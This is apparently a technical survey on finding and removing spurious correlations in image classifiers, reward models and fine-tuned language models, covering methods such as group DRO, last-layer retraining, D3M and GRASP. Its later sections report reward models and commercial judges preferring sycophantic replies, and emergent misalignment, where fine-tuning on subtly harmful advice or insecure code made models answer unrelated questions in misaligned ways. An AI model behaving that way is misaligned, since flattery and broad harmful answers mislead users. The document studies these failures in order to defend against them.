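A developer who suspects a feature, such as the background in Waterbirds or bullet points in a chatbot's replies, still has to find out whether the trained model relies on it. They can compare accuracy across groups or between examples with more and less of the feature, or they can edit the feature and see whether the prediction changes. Each of these tests can give a positive result for reasons other than reliance.

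### Accuracy by group

A low score on water birds on land suggests that the model relies on the background, but it may also reflect the size of the group, since the training set has only 56 such images and models generalise less well from small groups. In one group DRO model trained by Sagawa and colleagues, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Small test groups also make the scores noisy. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 4 points.

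Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these explanations by deleting the backgrounds. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each one on ordinary test images and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
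|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

All four networks could recognise the birds, so a shortage of water birds on land explains little of the low scores. But a low worst-group score doesn't prove that a model learned the correlation from the training set being examined. The network in the last row was trained on the task without natural backgrounds, yet its worst-group accuracy was about the same as that of the network trained on the usual 95% correlation. Unfamiliar backgrounds may have interfered with its predictions, or it may have learned to associate water with water birds during pretraining on ImageNet.

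### Edits and placebos

Comparing examples that show a feature strongly with examples that show it weakly doesn't require group labels, because a program can score each example for the feature. But the two sets may also differ in other ways. For instance, an otter out of water might be farther from the camera.

Editing only the suspected feature is the test closest to the definition of exploiting it, but few edits change nothing else. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture that is harder to classify. If the digit is blacked out, the network may treat the black area as evidence for a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0.

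An edit can also fail to change the feature, which makes the model look less reliant than it is. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, an image generator replaced parts of pictures and a second model checked the results. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background between land and water.

Large edits can change a model's output regardless of what they show, so the test needs a placebo, such as replacing one land background with another. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos when it compared edits only with minor pixel changes, but none when it compared them with placebos.

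An editing test can miss redundant features. In another experiment, eight spurious features all pointed to the same label, so changing one rarely changed the prediction because the others outweighed it. Counting changed predictions detected none of the features in three of five runs. Measuring how far the model's score moved detected all eight.

### Spuriosity Rankings

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) applied the comparison between rich and poor examples to all of ImageNet. They started from a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because the units of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 classes, they selected the five units in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score.

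People then judged what each unit responded to by looking at the five images in the class that activated it most, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. The same unit can be core for one class and spurious for another. One unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Of the 5,000 class-unit pairs, people judged 630 spurious, spread over 357 classes. In a follow-up check, the heatmaps for 95.3% of the pairs marked the same cue in other images that strongly activated the unit.

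The *spuriosity* of an image $x$ in class $c$ is the average activation of the class's spurious units, after standardising each one:

$$\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here $S(c)$ is the set of spurious units for the class, $r_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are its mean and standard deviation over the class. Sorting otter images this way puts otters in rippling water at one end and otters on land at the other. The *spurious gap* is the difference in accuracy between the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest.

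All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on images without the spurious cues, by 10 to 30 points on average. The variance in these gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models, and the correlation between two models' class-by-class gaps averaged 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on how it was trained. This supports inspecting the data, but the correlation probably overstates how similar the models' biases are. Every model was tested on the same 20 images per class, so if the ten images of otters on land happened to be blurry, all the models would have shown a larger gap for otters.

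Gaps were negative in 15.7% of the classes, meaning that models were less accurate when the spurious cue was strong. For car wheels, the cue was the body of a car. Models were on average 54.2 points less accurate when it was strong, and they often answered with a type of car instead. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-spuriosity images contained several objects, compared with 8% of the low-spuriosity ones. A gap can therefore reflect ambiguous labels rather than reliance on a cue, although the test also helps find those labels.

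To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. They stopped when the gap fell below 5 points. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 points and validation accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class or on misclassified images did not close the gap, and using misclassified images also lowered accuracy more.

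The method also works on smaller datasets. Wang and colleagues kept the ImageNet network's units and trained only a new last layer for each task. On Waterbirds, they found units that responded to backgrounds. On CelebA, they found units that linked hair colour to skin colour, although most researchers who use the dataset look only for a bias related to gender.

### Gradient probes for a frozen model

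Developers sometimes have a trained model without its training data or the means to retrain it. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for spurious features in such a model using only a set of images with class labels.

They cut the images that the model assigns to a class into patches and record the model's internal activations on each patch. A standard method for factorising matrices then breaks these activations down into about ten "concepts", such as sea or feathers, that add up to the original activations. For each misclassified image, they calculate how its activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the loss $L$, and take one step in that direction:

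$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. If a model mistakes a land bird over water for a water bird, the step should remove the "sea" concept. If it misses a water bird on land, the step should add "sea". The bias score of concept $k$ for class $y$ is the average of two rates:

$$S_{y,k}=\tfrac12\left(E^{y,k}_{FN}+E^{y,k}_{FP}\right)$$

$E_{FN}$ is how often the step switches the concept on in images of the class that the model missed, minus how often it switches the concept off. $E_{FP}$ is how often the step switches the concept off in images that the model wrongly assigned to the class, minus how often it switches the concept on.

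On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 reliably corresponded to backgrounds. Vitry and colleagues then subtracted these concepts from the model's activations each time it classified an image, and rescaled the result to the activations' original length. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

With the same settings on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal averaged 45.4%, but its results varied so widely that the comparison is weak. The CelebA concepts seemed to describe the length and shape of hair and were only weakly correlated with gender. A trait spread over the whole face may be hard to capture in small patches.

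The method assumes that spurious features cause most mistakes. But a model could also misclassify a water bird half hidden by reeds because the bird's core features are hard to see, and the method might then treat a core concept as spurious. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse, and an accurate model may not make enough.

### Balancing the groups

If a developer can retrain the model and knows which group each example belongs to, the simplest repair is *balanced resampling*, which draws training examples from every group equally often. With $n$ examples in $m$ groups, this amounts to giving each example in group $g$ the weight

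$$w_g=\frac{n}{m\,n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the size of the group. The weights average 1 over the training set. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights of the groups during training. At each step, it draws an example from a random group $g$, raises that group's weight $q_g$ according to the loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the new weight:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell$$

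The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the model change, respectively. The table compares the two methods on Waterbirds. For group DRO, the losses shown are assumed values, all four group weights start at 0.25, and each group is drawn once. The table uses $\eta_q = 1$, which is unrealistically large but makes the change in the weights visible.

| Group | Images | Share of training set | Resampling weight per image | Assumed loss | Group DRO weight per group |
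|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Land birds over water | 184 | 3.8% | 6.51 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 21.41 | 1.5 | 0.49 |
| Water birds over water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 1.13 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Resampling gives each group a quarter of the total weight throughout training, so an image of a water bird on land counts 62 times as much as one of a land bird on land. Group DRO gives water birds on land about half the weight here because their loss is high, and would reduce their share if another group became harder. A developer could also balance the groups by discarding images, but keeping 56 from each group would leave only 224 of the 4,795.

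Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods after tuning each one:

| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: resampling | Worst group: group DRO | Average: standard | Average: resampling | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

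On MNLI, resampling seems to have emphasised the rarest group too much, at the expense of the others.

Neither method helps much if the network can memorise the training set. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so how the groups are weighted hardly matters. With ordinary settings and long training, group DRO reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA, the same as standard training. It needed either early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights to do better.

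Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because models generalise less well on small groups. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the land birds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Retraining the last layer

Since the Waterbirds networks could recognise birds against grey backgrounds, Kirichenko and colleagues reasoned that the problem was how the last layer weighted the features. Their method, *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), trains a network the standard way, discards its last layer, and trains a new one on a small set in which all the groups are the same size. If $g(x)$ stands for the features that the rest of the network extracts, the new layer $W$ minimises

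$$\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell(Wg(x),y)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_1$$

where $\hat D$ is the balanced set. The last term penalises large weights, so the layer tends to drop features it doesn't need. For $\hat D$, they kept all the validation images in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. They repeated this ten times with different random selections and averaged the resulting layers.

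| Dataset | Worst group: standard | Worst group: DFR | Average: standard | Average: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR matches or comes close to group DRO on all four datasets, and training the new layer takes only minutes. However, the comparison on Waterbirds favours DFR because its balanced set contains 133 water birds on land, while the other methods train on 56.

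DFR can't recover a core feature that the network never learned. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four spurious features, each easier to learn than the animals. Retraining the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network on them gave 71.3%. A network can also learn a feature in its early layers and lose it before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore trained the new classifier on features selected from every layer, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several test sets.

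### Removing the examples that do the damage

Balancing treats all members of a group alike, although some may contribute much more to the bias than others. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, estimate the effect of each training example separately. They approximate the model's confidence in the correct label of a validation example $z$ as a sum over the examples $D$ in the training set:

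$$f(z;D)\approx\sum_{i\in D}\tau(z)_i$$

Here $\tau(z)_i$ is the contribution of training example $i$, which they estimate from the gradients of 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data. They average these contributions over each group $g$ in the validation set to get $\tau(g)_i$, then combine the groups, giving more weight to those with a higher loss $\ell_g$:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

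D3M deletes every training example with a negative $A_i$ and trains a new model. Suppose two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.1, which give them weights of 0.80 and 0.20. An image that lowers confidence by 0.02 in the first group and raises it by 0.05 in the second has an $A_i$ of about −0.006, so D3M would delete it even though its unweighted average effect is positive.

D3M uses group labels only for the validation data. A variant called Auto-D3M needs none there either. It finds the direction in which the contribution vectors of the validation examples differ most, and uses it to split each class into two artificial groups. The assumption is that if a model handles a set of images badly, its predictions on them probably depend on different training examples. Jain and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

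| Method | CelebA (age) | CelebA (hair) | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| JTT | 61.0% | 81.6% | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| DFR | 70.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 74.7% |
| Auto-D3M | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |

The ranking depends partly on tuning. JTT's 63.6% on Waterbirds is far below the 86.7% that its developers reported. Auto-D3M was also partly manual on MNLI, where Jain and colleagues looked through the directions and chose one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

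In the age task, most of the young people pictured are women and most of the old people are men. Balancing the groups would mean deleting about 30,000 of the 50,000 images, but D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. The deleted images often came from recognisable subgroups, such as "young" people with grey hair. Many were mislabelled, so some of the improvement may come from removing errors. Deleting all the images in the five most harmful subgroups raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. D3M raised it further, but a person can easily review a list of five subgroups.

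Jain and colleagues also used Auto-D3M on ImageNet, where nobody had labelled the groups. It separated pictures of tench, a fish, by whether they included a person. Removing the harmful examples improved accuracy on the weaker group without significantly affecting overall accuracy.

### Surface biases in reward models

In preference data, surface features of the responses tend to occur together. For example, responses with more jargon are often longer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used edits to isolate five of these features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

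For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite a response to each one to exaggerate the feature. Rewriting can introduce other changes, so they then had the model rewrite the exaggerated response back into a plain version. They compared the exaggerated response with this plain version instead of the original, so that both had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

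They calculated two rates for each feature. If $m_i$ is 1 when the model scores the exaggerated response higher in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ records the same for the human majority, then over $N$ pairs

$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i|m_i-h_i|$$

A skew above 50% is not a fault if people share the preference. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority of people disagree.

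Four open reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness or jargon. The models chose the response with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, so disagreement was lowest for lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, which chose the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

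All four reward models had trained on the same preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples of it. When only one response used a list, annotators had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the correlation between a feature and the preferred response averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The reward models may therefore have amplified slight preferences in the data. But Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a model on data without these imbalances, so they have not shown that the imbalances caused the models' reliance on the features.

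Movva and colleagues corrected a reward model by swapping the labels on existing pairs, while Bharadwaj and colleagues made new pairs. They took training examples in which neither response had the feature, used a language model to add it to the rejected response, and left the preference labels unchanged. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed.

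Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by 3.4 points for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had favoured these two features no more than people did.

The new pairs are likely to cause overcorrection because the response with the exaggerated feature is always the rejected one. The feature now predicts rejection, which is a spurious correlation in the opposite direction. Adding the feature to the chosen response equally often would avoid this.

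### What removal costs

Making a model ignore a spurious feature usually lowers its average accuracy on data like the training set, because the feature helps there. DFR lowered it by about four points on Waterbirds and five on CivilComments. The loss can be much larger when the core feature is hard to learn. In the task with cats, dogs and four spurious features, standard training scored 99.2% on ordinary test images, but accuracy using the animals alone was only about 73%.

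The lost accuracy matters mainly if the correlation will hold where the model is used. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet model on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell slightly, because backgrounds help to identify the objects in them. Similarly, a reward model that ignored lists would match people's preferences less closely, since people often find lists useful. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a result by Khani and Liang (2021) that removing a spurious feature can affect some groups much more than others.

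### Shifting to a second spurious feature

Removing one spurious feature can also increase the errors caused by another, which Li and colleagues call the Whac-A-Mole problem. On UrbanCars, they measured the gap in accuracy when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is, and when both are. Methods that reduced the background gap tended to widen the object gap, and vice versa. In a later test in *Peel, Don't Whack*, JTT closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

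*Peel, Don't Whack* explains this with a simple linear model in which each feature casts a vote. The strength of a vote is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is how often the feature matches the label in training. In UrbanCars, the background and the object each match 95% of the time, so each has a strength of 2.9. Suppose the car itself is a reliable guide 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.2. The model is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh the votes against it:

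| Test images | Before removing the background | After removing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Only the object is unusual | 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2 (right) | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 (wrong) |
| Both are unusual | 2.2 − 2.9 − 2.9 = −3.6 (wrong) | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 (wrong) |

The object affects the prediction as strongly as before, but errors increase because the background no longer cancels out that effect on these images. In this model, removing a feature can therefore harm particular groups, but it never lowers worst-group accuracy. A developer also doesn't have to remove every spurious feature, as long as the core feature outweighs those that remain.

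The same pattern appeared in real photographs when *Peel, Don't Whack* added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both randomised.

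Bad edits do more harm when a second spurious feature, such as a watermark, remains in the images. In 5% of the training images with randomised backgrounds, *Peel, Don't Whack* replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the watermark now seemed to predict the label more reliably than the bird did. Randomising both the background and the watermark reduced the harm from such mistakes.

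A developer who removes one feature should therefore retest every combination of the others, but can do this only for features they know about. In an experiment with eight spurious features, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. A developer who knew about only the four randomised features would have had no test that showed this drop. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* likewise criticises researchers' usual tests of these repairs for confirming only that a model avoids the known spurious features, not that it uses the core ones instead.

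## Training-side interventions that leave the data unexamined

Developers who change the training procedure don't have to name the spurious feature, but each kind of change relies on its own assumption about how spurious features differ from core ones.

### Strong regularisation and early stopping

*Regularisation* keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The most common form, weight decay, adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large weights to the average loss. Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted every example. Spurious features usually need smaller weights and less training than the core feature, so both methods tend to leave them in place, although either could remove a spurious feature that needed larger weights or longer training.

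Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty and early stopping both did badly on Waterbirds under standard training. On CelebA, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%, and early stopping lowered it to 25.0%. On MNLI, early stopping made almost no difference. Regularisation helped greatly only when combined with group DRO, which requires group labels.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, explain how a penalty can increase reliance on a spurious feature. In the simplest version of their model, the label equals a core feature plus noise, and a spurious feature has a correlation of $\rho$ with the core one. If both features have a variance of 1 and data are plentiful, linear regression with a penalty gives them the weights

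$$w_c=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_s=\frac{\rho\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

Without a penalty, the core feature gets a weight of 1 and the spurious one gets 0. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.23, and with $\lambda=1$ they are 0.37 and 0.28. Sharing the weight reduces the penalty because the penalty is on squares, so two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1.

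Bombari and Mondelli proved that the penalty strength that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will therefore tend to get a model that relies on that feature to some degree.

Other evidence from 2025 is more favourable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) examines methods that use masks to show an image model which regions to ignore. On one dataset, methods that also used weight decay had about the same worst-group accuracy however many masks they received, so the weight decay seems to have produced much of the benefit. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises a network's internal representations instead of its weights, and reports much better worst-group accuracy than weight decay on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, strengthening the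 penalty raised accuracy on blond men and blond women until both exceeded the average. Since blond is the rarer label, the penalty may partly have corrected an imbalance between the labels.

### Class balancing

*Class balancing* corrects that imbalance by giving every label equal influence. It assumes that the groups a model fails on mostly have the rarer label. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions: discarding examples of the common label (subsetting), drawing examples of the rare label more often (upsampling), and giving them more weight in the loss (upweighting).

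The assumption suits CelebA, where blond men are the rarest group. Subsetting keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the training set from 0.9% to 2.9%. The assumption suits Waterbirds less well, because cutting the land birds to the number of water birds would leave only about 56 of the 184 land birds over water. LaBonte and colleagues found that subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

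Balancing the labels does not remove the spurious correlation. After subsetting CelebA, guessing "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess that ignores gender. Before subsetting, knowing the person's gender did not improve the best guess. The improvement for blond men therefore probably comes from the model answering "blond" more often, not from it ignoring gender.

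Upsampling and upweighting can also stop working if training continues too long. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose and then collapsed, probably because the network memorised the few examples it was repeatedly trained on. LaBonte and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding some examples with the common label, then upsampling those with the rarer label. On CivilComments, they cut the ratio between the labels from nearly 8:1 to 3:1 before upsampling and reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%.

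Discarding data can reduce a model's error on the group where it performs worst, even though the model has less to learn from. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) explains this for classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. A larger class tends to contain more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller class. Cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller one corrects this imbalance.

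Class balancing needs no group labels for training, but they still help with tuning. Idrissi found that sampling each class equally often gave an average worst-group accuracy of 76.2% across four datasets when the validation data had group labels, and 13.1 points less when it didn't. LaBonte and colleagues had more success tuning without group labels by using accuracy on the worst *class* instead. On all three datasets they tested, this led to the same choice of balancing method as worst-group accuracy.

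### Spectral decoupling

Another approach is to stop a model from becoming very confident based on one feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the loss that most classifiers use. If $z$ is the model's output in favour of the correct label, this loss scales each example's contribution to the training update by $1/(1+e^z)$. This factor is 0.5 when the model is undecided, but only 0.007 when $z=5$, so a network learns almost nothing about the birds from images it already classifies confidently by their background.

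*Spectral decoupling* replaces the penalty on weights with a penalty on the outputs $\hat y_i$:

$$\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\hat y_i^2$$

Here the labels $y_i$ are 1 or −1. With $\lambda=0.1$, the ideal output for a single example has the same sign as its label and a magnitude of about 1.6, which corresponds to 84% confidence. The penalty discourages extreme outputs from the dominant feature, so weaker features can contribute more. This approach relies on the core feature being among those weaker ones.

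In a test on digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, with label errors limiting the best possible score to 75%. When the digits were removed and only the colour remained, the network did as badly as one with standard training, which showed that it still used colour. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, which a developer could not normally do.

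On CelebA, a version that pulled the outputs towards a target instead of zero, with a separate target and penalty for each class, raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by 3 points. The separate targets could also make up for the shortage of blond faces, so class balancing may explain part of the gain.

The tests of the optimiser Muon with a faint spurious pixel showed that learning features more evenly isn't always an advantage. Spectral decoupling might have the same drawback if the core feature is already dominant.

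### Ensembles trained to disagree

If several rules fit the training data, a developer can train a set of models that each learn a different one. Two methods from 2022 do this with unlabelled images in which the features no longer coincide. D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains an ordinary model first. It then trains a second one to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. If the two models give probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the same label, the second model's extra loss is

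$$-\log\left[p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\right]$$

When the first model gives a 90% probability that a picture shows a water bird, the second model's extra loss is 1.71 if it also gives 90% and 0.20 if it gives 10%. On images that joined a digit to a photograph, the second model learned to use the photograph, which had gone unused under standard training.

DivDis, by Lee, Yao and Finn, trains several output layers on one shared network and makes their predictions on unlabelled images as independent as possible. A person then chooses one of the layers by using a few new labels or inspecting what each layer responds to.

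Both methods assume that the unlabelled images include exceptions to the spurious correlation. If every unlabelled water bird were over water, the models could disagree only by getting some birds wrong or by relying on some other difference. Disagreement doesn't show which model uses the core feature. That information has to come from outside the training data, as with the digits whose label could stand for either shape or colour.

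### Larger and better pretrained models

A pretrained model may already recognise the core feature, which makes that feature easier to use during fine-tuning. Switching to a better starting model as a remedy assumes that pretraining strengthened the core feature more than the spurious one. CLIP's reliance on watermarks shows that this assumption can fail.

LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With suitable class balancing, larger models had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted the training set perfectly and up to 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, increasing model size made little difference or reduced worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments.

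More recent evidence on much larger language models is also mixed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* tests Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models answered questions about a passage, but the preferred response in the affected training examples was always "no answer". When the share of these examples rose from 10% to 90%, the largest model's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 7.0% under supervised fine-tuning, a bigger drop than for either smaller model. With a different training algorithm, its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

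### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO

The same experiments compare three post-training algorithms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the preferred responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs and makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, with both changes measured from the starting model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses marked as good or bad.

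The table gives accuracy with 10% and 90% of the training data affected, averaged over the three model sizes, for six of the nine planted patterns:

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Mathematics: answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
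| Passages: answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Passages: answers come late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Passages: response is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: only three words allowed | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

The researchers conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in mathematics, while SFT is stronger on questions about passages. But most of those differences already exist at the 10% level, so they are weak evidence about spurious correlations. The change between the levels is better evidence. SFT had by far the largest drops, and DPO lost no more than 3 points in any of the nine tests, although its scores in two of them were near zero and could barely fall.

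This does not show that DPO is better at ignoring spurious features. SFT used three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO used one pass at 0.000003. The DPO models may have learned less of the planted pattern simply because training changed them less.

### Staying close to the original model

A developer can limit such changes deliberately by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

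$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{KL}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model. After training on subtly harmful legal advice, a model with 7 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions. With the penalty, the figure was 2.2%.

The penalty assumes that the desired behaviour is close to what the model already does. In a test of algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped, models given standard fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but models trained with the penalty scored 1% or less. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, so it may do less harm on ordinary tasks than it did on the algebra test.

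### GRASP

A more selective method would block only the unwanted change. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a way to do this without knowing what the unwanted change is. GRASP is for fine-tuning sets in which every example has a second trait besides the task. In the best-known case, the examples teach a model to write insecure code, but they also look as if someone hid the flaws on purpose. When other researchers presented the same code as educational, the model did not become broadly misaligned.

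GRASP uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes a model's weight matrices and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to each. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
2. Split each correction into a sum of simple parts with a singular value decomposition, and save the strongest part, $u_1v_1^\top$. This part responds to one pattern $v_1$ in the layer's input by adding one pattern $u_1$ to its output.
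3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model, removing the saved direction from the gradient $G$ at every step:

$$G\leftarrow G-(u_1^\top G\,v_1)\,u_1v_1^\top$$

The final model can still use anything the original weights encode along that direction, but fine-tuning can't strengthen it. Like Just Train Twice, GRASP needs a throwaway training run, but it uses the run to find a direction in the weights rather than to sort the examples.

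Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions:

- **The trait is consistent.** It pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, though more strongly in some than in others.
- **The task is varied.** Learning it changes the weights in many directions by similar amounts, as learning about many different security flaws might.
- **The link between trait and task is surprising.** The original model does not expect them to occur together, so learning the link changes the weights much more than learning the task does.

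Under these assumptions, they prove that the saved direction is close to the trait's true direction, $u_Sv_S^\top$:

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt r}-\text{noise}$$

Here $a$ and $m$ measure how strongly, on average, the trait and the task affect the weights, and $r$ is the number of directions the task is spread over. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 means a perfect match.

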